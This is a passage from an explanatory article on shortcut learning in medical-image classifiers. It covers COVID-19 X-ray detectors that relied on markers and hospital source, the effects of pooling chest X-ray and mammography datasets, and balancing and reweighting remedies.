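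These experiments showed that a high score on an internal test was no evidence of diagnostic ability, but they didn't show what a network would use if it were given the whole image, including the lungs.

### Performance at new hospitals

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) of the University of Washington studied that question in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained their own networks using the methods of published studies, because developers had mostly released instructions rather than trained networks. Their results therefore apply to a way of building classifiers and don't directly measure any one published system.

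The first dataset followed the common practice of taking each class from a different source, combining 408 COVID-19 images of 262 patients from the online repository with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second was meant to be better matched. Both classes came from the Valencian region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 images from a group of public hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital.

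Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images, according to figures from the study quoted in *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* (Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues, 2022). DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half the predictive performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from chance (an AUC of 0.5), because the margin above chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

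Such a drop could have causes other than shortcuts. Larger networks may be more prone to picking up spurious patterns, so the researchers tried two simpler models, but their performance fell by as much. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently. Images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with a normal X-ray. When the researchers repeated the evaluation, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the performance gap remained.

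This still leaves ordinary domain shift, so stronger evidence had to come from the networks' responses to particular parts of the image.

### Markers, borders and shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left-right markers, as well as arrows that authors had drawn on published images. In some COVID-19 images, the most strongly highlighted areas were the bottom corners or the diaphragm, where radiologists don't usually look for the disease.

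Next, the researchers trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing COVID-19 ones, and the reverse. Doing this well requires learning whatever distinguishes the two sets of images. When adding COVID-19, the networks made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. Since the lungs and the markers changed together, this test couldn't separate their effects.

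The researchers edited X-rays by hand to test whether the left-right markers affected predictions. They swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the predicted odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log odds more.

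They similarly tested the effect of the patient's position. Shoulders tended to touch the upper edge of the image in the COVID-19 set and to sit lower in the negative set. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. These are individual examples, and even a large change in odds may not reverse a diagnosis if the original score was extreme. But neither edit changed the lungs, so in these examples the networks were responding to something other than disease.

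### Why better-matched data did not help

Maguolo and Nanni had suggested looking for negative images that resembled the ones in the COVID-19 repository. The Spanish dataset was a reasonable attempt at something similar, and DeGrave and colleagues expected it to contain fewer shortcuts. But networks trained on it also did well on its own test images and poorly on the first dataset.

Both classes came from the same region, but an image's hospital and date still determined its label. Pedrosa and colleagues, who used images from the same two collections, report that the negative images came from one hospital between 2009 and 2017. The COVID-19 images came from 11 hospitals between February and April 2020. Scanners and image processing can change a good deal in the years between the two sets.

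In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative images. No combination of institution and class would then be empty, but prevalence could still differ between institutions.

### Shortcuts that an external test misses

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that some may work just as well there. The direction of the X-ray beam may be one such shortcut. Hospitals usually take chest X-rays from back to front, but often from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. If COVID-19 patients are sicker than the other patients at both the training and test hospitals, the beam direction predicts the disease at both.

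Suppose 80% of COVID-19 patients and 20% of other patients have front-to-back images at each of two hospitals. A classifier that recognises only the direction would have an AUC of 0.80 on both the internal and external tests, which would wrongly suggest that it generalises. At a third hospital that takes every image the same way, its AUC would be 0.50. Calculating the AUC separately for each direction would have revealed the problem at the start, as matching patients did for the hip-fracture classifier.

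DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise beam direction or the patient's sex still worked at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either cue at both the original hospitals and the new ones. The difference in patient position also held across their two datasets. Their external test data, like the training data, took positive and negative images from separate collections. Part of the 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts that the datasets share.

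The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from recognising COVID-19. They reason that shortcuts account for the half that disappeared and for some of the half that remained. That seems plausible, but they attribute the entire drop to shortcuts and didn't measure how much of the remaining performance was due to shortcuts.

### How common the problems were

A systematic review of papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 suggests that weak data and testing were the norm. The reviewers searched for machine-learning models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, judged 415 relevant from their titles and abstracts, and kept 320 after reading the full texts. Only 62 of these documented their methods well enough for a detailed assessment, and the reviewers considered none of the models ready for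 clinical use.

Of the 62 papers, 55 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, most often in the choice of patients. Sixteen used the collection of children's X-rays as a control group, often without mentioning the children's ages. Forty-eight reported only internal tests. The review also criticised problems unrelated to pooling, including small samples and missing confidence intervals, and it covered models trained on private hospital data.

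The reviewers coined the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one had combined several datasets without realising that one of them already contained another. A developer using such a collection could easily test a model on its own training images. One research team did this when it reported an external test on a dataset that included both of the datasets used for training.

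Later studies of the datasets themselves found similar faults. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual et al., 2021) reports that the released datasets mostly combined pre-pandemic collections with new COVID-19 ones. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto et al., 2023) examines 19 datasets and attributes part of the problem to careless mixing in the rush for early results.

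These models probably affected few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors relied on laboratory tests. At least one system, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it's unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Mixed sources and single hospitals compared

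Pedrosa and colleagues compared a mixed training set with data from single hospitals. The mixed set had 284,793 X-rays. Most of the negative ones came from collections made before the pandemic, and nearly all the positive ones came from COVID-19 collections. They trained a network on this set, then retrained copies of the network on three other datasets. One was the Valencian data, in which each class had its own source. The other two came from single hospitals in Granada, Spain, and Vila Nova de Gaia, Portugal. The AUCs below are averages over five training runs.

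| Test images | Source of the two classes | Network trained on the mixed set | Network retrained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mostly different collections | 0.993 | – |
| Valencian region | Different collections and years | 0.644 | 0.984 |
| Granada | One hospital, same equipment | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Vila Nova de Gaia | One hospital | 0.586 | 0.725 |

Networks were nearly perfect only when each class came from a different source. The Valencian network's AUC also dropped, from 0.984 to an average of between 0.60 and 0.77 on the other three datasets.

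The datasets also differed in difficulty. The mixed set contained mostly severe cases, while the Portuguese one included everyone the hospital had tested over four months, many of them probably at an early stage. As a rough control for difficulty, two radiologists labelled a sample of the images. The networks trained on the mixed and Valencian data clearly outperformed the radiologists on those datasets, but the networks retrained on the Granada and Vila Nova de Gaia data had no clear advantage there. The radiologists couldn't use the markers, even unintentionally, because the researchers had blacked out all writing on the X-rays.

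The external results give little indication that the networks had found subtle signs of disease that radiologists overlook. Such signs should have helped at other hospitals too.

### How much real disease the networks detected

COVID-19 produces visible changes in the lungs, and networks probably learned at least some of them. The generative networks altered the lungs in the expected way, and the classifiers' saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. It remains uncertain how much these changes contributed to the reported scores.

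One test for spurious correlations is to show the network only the lungs. In *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020) compiled more than 79,500 images from different sources and isolated the lungs before classifying them. Their network still distinguished COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs with 91.5% accuracy. Markers and borders outside the lungs cannot explain this result, but contrast, compression or a child's smaller chest still could. Zech and colleagues had already found that most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough to identify its source.

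Data from one hospital are more convincing. Maguolo and Nanni cite Castiglioni and colleagues, who trained a classifier on their own collection of 250 positive and 250 negative images and reached an AUC of 0.80. They also cite Tabik and colleagues, who made the Granada dataset and whose classifier was 97% accurate for severe cases, 88% for moderate ones and 66% for mild ones, but couldn't detect the disease in patients without symptoms. One would expect this pattern from a classifier that responds to lung damage, and the scanner can't explain it because the hospital used the same equipment for every image.

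Pedrosa and colleagues also retrained their mixed-source network on the radiologists' labels to make it rely more on real signs of disease. An X-ray from a COVID-19 patient with no visible signs now counted as normal, which put negative examples inside the COVID-19 collections and weakened the link between source and label. The average AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.931 on the mixed set but rose from 0.586 to 0.657 at the Portuguese hospital, and the network gave more weight to the affected parts of the lungs.

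They then calculated the retrained network's AUC separately for each type of X-ray machine at that hospital, so that differences between machines could not raise the score. The AUC averaged 0.79 on one type used in the wards and intensive care, but only 0.58 on the emergency department's machine, which the hospital used when patients first arrived. The radiologists also detected the smallest share of cases on the emergency department's machine, probably because many newly arrived patients had few visible signs of COVID-19.

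## 2023 onward: adding a second source can lower accuracy

The COVID-19 training sets were an extreme case, because each class came from a different source. More often, every hospital supplies both diseased and healthy images, and a developer has to decide whether to add images from another hospital. Early studies of chest X-rays and brain scans suggested that this was usually worthwhile, but they reported average performance. Compton and colleagues looked instead at the group that fared worst.

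### Four datasets, nine labels and 108 comparisons

They used four public collections of frontal chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH images and PadChest from Spain. There were nine labels: seven individual findings, one label for any of the seven, and one for no finding. Each label was a separate yes-or-no task. Prevalence varied widely between the collections, as these examples show:

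| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

For each label, the researchers trained a network on each collection alone and on each pair, with three random seeds. The network was a DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet. They reduced the X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels and kept all of a patient's images in the same split. From each training run, they kept the version with the highest macro-F1 on validation images. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and macro-F1 averages it over the diseased and healthy classes.

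The researchers compared a network trained on images from one hospital with a network trained on images from that hospital and a second one, testing both networks on new images from both hospitals. They made 108 comparisons, one for each combination of four first hospitals, three possible second hospitals and nine labels. This design favours pooling, because only the pooled network had trained on images from both test hospitals.

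Even so, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. Pooling also gave the network more images, so Compton and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pooled set cut down to the size of the first hospital's dataset. The share of comparisons with a loss rose to 51%, which shows that some of the benefit of pooling had come from having more images.

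The 43% figure doesn't mean that pooling usually does harm, because random variation would lower accuracy in about half of the comparisons even if adding a hospital made no difference. The comparisons also overlap, since the study compares each pooled network with two single-hospital ones. For example, it compares the network trained on MIMIC-CXR and NIH with one trained only on MIMIC-CXR and with one trained only on NIH. The 108 comparisons therefore rest on 54 combinations of label and hospital pair. The pattern in the losses is better evidence that pooling did damage.

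### Which groups lost accuracy

Suppose disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. A classifier that used only the hospital would call every image from A diseased and every image from B healthy. It would be right about A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, which Compton and colleagues call the shortcut group, and wrong about A's healthy patients and B's diseased ones, the leftover group. Each of these combines two groups in the sense used so far. If a network starts to use the hospital as a shortcut, its accuracy should rise in the shortcut group and fall in the leftover group. Learning to detect the disease better should not lower accuracy in either.

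In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell (79%), accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group. The fall in the leftover group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pooled network's worst group was one of the two leftover groups in 44 of the 47. Since worst-group accuracy fell, that group must have lost accuracy, whatever the reason.

The rise in the shortcut group's accuracy is more informative, because it counts against the explanation that the pooled network had just become less likely to predict disease at both hospitals. That change would raise accuracy on healthy patients and lower it on diseased patients. The shortcut and leftover groups each contain diseased patients from one hospital and healthy patients from the other, so their accuracies would tend to move in the same direction. They moved in opposite directions, which requires a change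 that differs between hospitals.

The networks could easily have learned such a difference. Compton and colleagues trained a network to identify which collection an X-ray came from, using a square cut from its centre. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, about a thousandth of the image, the network was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert apart from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. A patch that small can't show the outline of the heart or a marker at the edge, so the network presumably used something like contrast or noise.

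The researchers also examined the disease networks' learned features, the 1,024 numbers each network computes just before its final answer. A linear classifier given these numbers could identify the hospital almost perfectly, but it detected the disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy. They tested hospital identification separately on diseased and healthy images so that the classifier could not use disease to infer the hospital.

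This shows that information about the source was available to the networks, not that they used it. Distinguishing hospitals couldn't have helped networks trained on a single hospital, yet their features separated the sources just as well, including sources absent from training. The signal was also spread across many of the 1,024 numbers, so a developer couldn't remove it by deleting a few.

### Prevalence and the difficulty of the disease

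For most diseases, adding a second hospital's data did more harm the rarer the disease was there relative to the first hospital. Compton and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted the change in worst-group accuracy from the disease and the logarithm of the prevalence ratio, with a separate slope for each disease. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.57.

That figure probably overstates the relationship. With nine labels, the regression has 18 adjustable numbers. If the researchers fitted and checked it on the same 108 results, as they seem to have done, it would reach a correlation of about 0.4 even on random data.

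The source-label correlation in a pool of MIMIC-CXR and NIH is equally strong whichever hospital came first, so it can't by itself explain why adding NIH to MIMIC-CXR is worse than adding MIMIC-CXR to NIH. The two cases differ in the single-hospital network used for comparison. A network trained where pneumonia is common predicts it more readily, so it misses fewer cases at either hospital. The pooled network therefore has to perform better to match it than to match a network trained where pneumonia is rare.

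Differences in prevalence don't fully explain these results. Between the highest and lowest collections, prevalence differed about fivefold for pneumonia and nearly sevenfold for cardiomegaly, yet adding a hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly and often did marked harm with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that this is because an enlarged heart is easier to see. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. A network that can detect the disease has less need to identify the hospital, which fits earlier experiments in which networks relied more on whichever feature was easier to extract. The researchers note other possible causes, including labels that mean different things in different collections, but they didn't test these explanations against one another.

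### What balancing changed

If unequal prevalence causes the drop in accuracy, equalising it should help. Compton and colleagues kept every image from the hospital with the higher prevalence and removed disease-free images from the other hospital until the prevalences matched.

Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 comparisons in which pooling had done harm, but in 14 of the 47 the developer would still have done better without the second hospital's images. Balancing also made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons in which pooling had helped.

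The results also depended on which dataset the researchers added. The table shows how often the two-hospital network had lower worst-group accuracy than the single-hospital one:

| Dataset added | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 33% | 11% |

Each row covers 27 comparisons, so balancing cut the number of harmful additions from 47 to about 21. Of these, 14 were already harmful before balancing, so in about seven cases balancing turned a gain over the single hospital into a loss.

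Discarding images is a likely reason for the failures. To balance pneumonia between MIMIC-CXR and NIH, a developer would have to discard about 91,000 of the 113,000 NIH images. With the size of the training set held fixed, balancing made the pooled network worse in 16% of tasks, compared with 27% otherwise. Balancing helped most where the prevalences differed most, whichever dataset had the higher one. It can also fail for a theoretical reason, which the next section explains.

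We would expect that last finding if balancing works by removing a shortcut, but this way of balancing also changes the overall prevalence. In the pneumonia example, about 5.1% of the images in the unbalanced pool show the disease, compared with 6.8% in the balanced one. A network trained on the balanced pool will predict pneumonia more readily at both hospitals, and that alone would raise accuracy on diseased patients, the group that networks usually classify worst. So we can't credit all of the improvement to breaking the link between hospital and disease. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by holding overall prevalence constant in their pneumonia cohorts.

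### The effect of a fixed cut-off

Worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off for calling an image positive. The networks had one output for disease and one for its absence. If the larger output decided the answer, as is usual, the cut-off was a probability of 50%, which a rare disease reaches only with strong evidence. At MIMIC-CXR's pneumonia prevalence of 6.8%, the odds before looking at the image are about 1 to 14, so the findings must have a likelihood ratio above 14 for the probability to pass 50%. At NIH's prevalence of 1.3%, the ratio must be above 75.

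A well-calibrated network trained on MIMIC-CXR alone would require a ratio of about 14 for every image. Adding NIH raises the required ratio to about 19 for both hospitals if the network can't distinguish them. If it can, the ratio stays near 14 for MIMIC-CXR and rises to 75 for NIH. Many NIH patients with pneumonia would then drop from above the cut-off to below it, even if the network had become no worse at detecting pneumonia.

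Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make this objection more generally in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They show that even the best possible predictor usually performs differently across groups when the groups differ in prevalence or in other ways. If the input reveals the group, the best predictor behaves almost the same whether or not it also receives the group as a separate input. A performance gap between hospitals, or a drop in performance for the worst group, can therefore result from estimating each patient's probability correctly, so it doesn't prove that the network was badly trained.

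The objection is reasonable when applied to the 47 losses. A median worst-group accuracy of 0.16 for pneumonia means the typical network misclassified about five in six patients in its worst group. No hospital would screen for pneumonia with such a cut-off, and the results might look different at a more sensible one. But the harm remains for a developer who uses one cut-off everywhere, and the objection also depends on the prevalences staying the same.

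Setting a separate cut-off for each hospital would repair the damage only if the network still ranked patients well. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina, using one dataset at a time, and tested them on two others. The average AUC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.913 to 0.702, limiting what separate cut-offs could achieve. With the original cut-offs, specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared) fell from 0.870 to 0.506, and sensitivity (the share of glaucoma cases found) fell from 0.831 to 0.726.

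Rahman and colleagues then chose new cut-offs using a labelled tenth of the new images. Specificity recovered to 0.670, but sensitivity dropped to 0.609, and the average of the two rose only from 0.616 to 0.639. A new cut-off can trade one kind of error for another, but it can't improve how the model ranks the images.

### Choosing the network without regard to groups

A second objection is that Compton and colleagues chose which version of each network to keep by its macro-F1, which takes no account of hospitals. A version that relied heavily on the hospital could therefore be chosen if it did well overall. They acknowledge this, and say they used the same procedure for single and pooled hospitals to isolate the effect of the added data.

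In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a rule can reduce worst-group accuracy. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and on six of these they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Compared with an ideal rule that always picked the version with the best worst-group accuracy, picking the version with the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points. Picking by overall AUC lowered it by 8.4 points, and picking by the lower of the two classes' F1 scores, the closest of their main rules to macro-F1, lowered it by 5.1.

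The best practical rule was to pick the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class. It lost only 1.8 points and needs no information about groups, so a developer with pooled X-rays could have used this better rule without knowing which hospital each image came from.

A better rule might not have eliminated the 47 losses, because the single-hospital networks would have improved too. The comparison would change only if the pooled networks improved more, which is plausible because they have an extra shortcut that raises their overall scores. The 43% is best read as an estimate for developers who add a hospital and otherwise train as before.

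Yang and colleagues also give a reason not to optimise for worst-group accuracy alone. On some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning a larger share of their positive predictions were false alarms. This can be a serious problem in screening, where most patients are healthy.

### Adding cancers to a mammography dataset

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) measured AUC within a single source, so neither a fixed cut-off nor a difference in prevalence between test hospitals can explain its result. The study started with NLBSD, a dataset of 5,997 mammography examinations from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. Only 149 were suspicious enough for the programme to recall the patient, so a developer would naturally look for more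 positive cases.

The researchers took the added images from two public collections. CBIS-DDSM contains digitised film mammograms, and CMMD contains digital mammograms from China. Both consist of abnormalities confirmed by biopsy, some of them benign, and neither includes normal screening examinations. All negative images in the pooled training set therefore came from NLBSD, and every image from the other two collections was labelled positive.

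They took an image encoder that other researchers had trained on mammograms, kept it fixed, and trained only a linear layer that turned its description of each image into a score. The test set was always the same fifth of NLBSD.

| Training images | AUC on NLBSD | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLBSD | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| NLBSD and CMMD positives | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| NLBSD and CBIS-DDSM positives | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
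| NLBSD and both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

All three drops in AUC were statistically significant, although the test overstated the certainty by treating several views of the same patient as independent. The difference between adding one collection and adding two is small compared with the margins of error. The sensitivities and specificities all use a single cut-off, chosen using the NLBSD-only model.

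The researchers had processed all images in the same way, cropping them to the breast, removing markers and scaling the brightness of each image to the same range. Even so, when they retrained the linear layer to identify which dataset each image came from, it reached an average AUC of 0.9998.

### Shortcut or domain shift

The source therefore predicted the label and the model could identify the source, which are the two conditions for a harmful shortcut. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that the added images drew the model towards detecting the source, but they name the main causes as domain shift and negative transfer, where training on one kind of data makes a model worse on another. Several details of their results favour this explanation over the shortcut.

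The AUC calculated within NLBSD fell, and specificity stayed level or dropped. The simplest source shortcut doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the scores of all NLBSD images equally and left that AUC unchanged. With a fixed cut-off, it would also have reduced sensitivity and raised specificity.

A subtler shortcut could still have caused the drop in AUC. Suppose the outside images have higher contrast than NLBSD's. A model that learns to treat high contrast as a sign of cancer will also rank NLBSD's images partly by contrast, which varies between patients and machines. This would add noise to the ranking and lower the AUC on NLBSD.

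But a model that used such a cue should have separated the outside positives from NLBSD's negatives with an AUC close to 1, and it apparently did not. The researchers also tested each model on a mixed set, with negatives from NLBSD and positives from both NLBSD and the added collections. The AUCs were between 0.648 and 0.653. The model trained with CMMD scored 0.653 on the mixed set and 0.644 on NLBSD alone. If half of the mixed set's positives came from CMMD, the model's AUC for separating them from NLBSD's negatives was only about 0.66. If a tenth did, it was about 0.73.

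It is odd that the model didn't use the source as a cue, since a linear layer on the same frozen features could identify the source almost perfectly. One possible reason is that the researchers kept the version with the highest AUC on validation images. If those images came only from NLBSD, this could have selected a version from early in training, before the model relied much on the source.

The makeup of the training batches may also explain the loss. Each batch had 80 images, and the researchers fixed the number of positives at 20, so positives from CMMD took the place of NLBSD's own. NLBSD's training portion has roughly 100 suspicious examinations with four views each, while CMMD has 3,712 images. If the researchers divided both datasets in the same proportions and drew positives at random, at most about three of the 20 came from NLBSD after they added CMMD. The model would then have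 learned mainly from clear abnormalities in images of other women, taken on other machines, and much less from subtle findings like those in the test set.

The result may not apply to other systems because the encoder was frozen. A fully trainable network might have improved by learning new features from the added cancers, but it could also have learned new source cues that lowered its accuracy. The single-source test set shows that adding the images lowered accuracy for this screening programme, but it can't separate the possible causes. A cleaner test would add both positive and negative images from an outside source, with the same prevalence as NLBSD. The source would then not predict the label, so any remaining loss would come from domain shift. CMMD and CBIS-DDSM can't supply the normal examinations needed for this test.

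Domain shift can lower accuracy even without a source-label correlation. Roy, Enam and colleagues (2025), in *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D. to handle Data Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to outline structures in medical images. Adding a second dataset improved the outlines on the first when the two were similar and worsened them when they were not. As with the brain-tumour scans, knowing an image's source helps a network much less in this task than in diagnosis.

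The chest X-ray results are harder to explain by domain shift alone, because the test set included the added hospital, so training on that hospital's images brought the training set closer to the test set. The results for the shortcut and leftover groups also moved in opposite directions, which points to the hospital as well. For the mammograms, the evidence better supports a change in the kind of positive case.

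In the glaucoma study, the two mechanisms may have acted together. Rahman and colleagues also trained networks on two datasets and tested them on the third. The average AUC was 0.695, no better than the 0.702 for networks trained on one dataset. The share of glaucoma images was 56% in one dataset, 35% in another and 26% in the third, so every combined training set contained both a source-label correlation and a mixture of cameras and image styles.

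### Choosing which source to add

A developer would like to know before training whether adding a data source will help or do harm. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using hospital records instead of images. They predicted which patients would die at 12 hospitals in a US intensive-care database, using 1,500 patient stays per hospital for training and 400 for testing. Unlike Compton and colleagues, they tested only on the original hospital.

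Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

Shen and colleagues explain the risk in terms of divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For the measures they consider, the divergence between pooled data and the test data is at most the weighted average of the parts' divergences from the test data. They prove that adding a source increases the training set's divergence from the test data whenever the new source's divergence exceeds that of the enlarged training set by a certain margin. The margin depends on how far the enlarged set's divergence lies below the weighted average.

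In earlier theorems, the upper limit on a model's error rises with divergence. The actual error can still fall when a source is added, because the model has more data to learn from. When the original training data already come from the test hospital, almost any addition will increase the divergence, so a larger divergence alone isn't enough to decide whether to add a source. It also doesn't explain the accuracy losses in the X-ray study, where adding the second hospital made the training data more like the test data.

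To choose between sources, the researchers used a form of dataset-recognition test. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish a candidate hospital's records, including the outcomes, from those of the test hospital. Scores near 0.5 for the candidate's records meant that the two hospitals were similar, while scores near 1 meant that they were very different. Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, races and sexes, or in their death rates, did not significantly predict performance.

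The classifier's score only weakly predicted how much AUC changed when a model trained at one hospital was used at another. The correlation was −0.30, so the score accounted for about 9% of the variation. This agrees with the earlier finding on photographs that how easily two datasets can be told apart is a poor predictor of how well a model will transfer between them.

Similarity was still somewhat useful for choosing which hospitals to add. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients. At another hospital, even adding data from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network.

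Adding data that improved average performance could still lower accuracy for a subgroup. At the hospital where the three most similar additions raised the AUC, accuracy in the worst-off demographic subgroup fell from 0.750 to 0.500. At another hospital, it rose from 0.583 to 0.833. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to small samples.

Later studies of hospital data suggest that how much a source helps depends heavily on where the model will be used. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports that some test hospitals benefited from almost any added data, so understanding the test hospital mattered more than understanding the added source. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which covers seven hospitals, training on all of them raised the average AUC by 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals. But fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community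 hospital data steadily reduced performance at the academic hospitals.

Adding a source can also leave accuracy on the original hospital's scans unchanged. *Automatic segmentation of spinal cord lesions in MS* reports that adding scans from a New York site to a training set from Munich did not make its network worse at outlining lesions on the Munich scans.

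## Attempts to break the correlation: balancing, mixing, harmonising and robust training

A developer who pools datasets can weaken the correlation between source and label before training by changing which images the training set contains or how much weight each one gets. The developer can also process the images to make their source harder to detect, or change the training procedure so that the network gains less from detecting it.

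### Balancing by removing or weighting images

Balancing gives every source the same prevalence, and undersampling does this by removing images. In the two-hospital example, A has 400 diseased and 600 healthy images, and B has 100 and 900. Under the rule that Compton and colleagues used, the developer keeps all of A and removes healthy images from B until its prevalence also reaches 40%. That leaves B with 100 diseased and 150 healthy images, so the developer discards 750 of the 2,000 images. This keeps all the diseased images, which are usually scarcer, but raises overall prevalence from 25% to 40%. To keep it at 25%, the developer could instead remove 200 diseased images from A and 600 healthy ones from B.

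Weighting keeps every image and changes how much an error on it counts during training. The weight is

weight = p(label) / p(label | source)

where p(label) is the label's share of the whole pool and p(label | source) is its share within the image's source.

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 400 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 | 250 |
| A, healthy | 600 | 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25 | 750 |
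| B, diseased | 100 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 | 250 |
| B, healthy | 900 | 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83 | 750 |

Each hospital now counts as 1,000 images with a prevalence of 25%, so knowing the hospital no longer helps predict the label. An image with the faint shadow gets a disease probability of 50% at either hospital, instead of 67% at A and 25% at B. A user who knows the local prevalence can correct this. Before looking at the image, the odds of disease are twice as high at A as in the weighted data, and a third as high at B. Multiplying the classifier's odds by 2 at A and by 1/3 at B therefore restores the 67% and 25%, and the user can change the multiplier when the prevalence changes.

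Weighting also makes the dataset less informative. The 100 diseased images from B count as 250, so any peculiarity of those patients is given two and a half times the weight. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this loss. For the diseased images it is 500² / (400 × 0.625² + 100 × 2.5²) = 320, so the 500 weighted images are about as informative as 320 unweighted ones. A large network can also memorise the 100 images from B, which lowers its training error without teaching it to recognise other diseased patients there. Compton and colleagues tested only undersampling, but they cite earlier work in which weighting did about as well after enough tuning.

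In their X-ray study, balancing repaired most but not all of the losses from adding a hospital. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) point out practical limits in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*. A developer may not know the prevalence in advance, or may have too few images to resample. Balancing also gets harder as the number of institutions grows, and someone who has received a trained model without its data can't use it.

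### Why balanced data can still mislead a classifier

Balancing makes source and label independent across the whole dataset, but the two can remain dependent among images that look alike. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli et al., 2022) presents a method to address this problem.

Suppose that disease adds one unit of brightness to an image, and so does hospital A's scanner. Brightness is all the classifier can see.

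| Brightness | Patients at A | Patients at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Healthy |
| 1 | Healthy | Diseased |
| 2 | Diseased | None |

Among images with brightness 1, the hospital determines the label. In the weighted data, 750 of these images are healthy ones from A and 250 are diseased ones from B, so the best guess is "healthy". The resulting classifier misclassifies every diseased patient at B and no one else. Its accuracy is 95% at the original prevalences and 80% if the two hospitals' prevalences are swapped. The classifier still depends on the link between hospital and disease, even though its training data had no such link.

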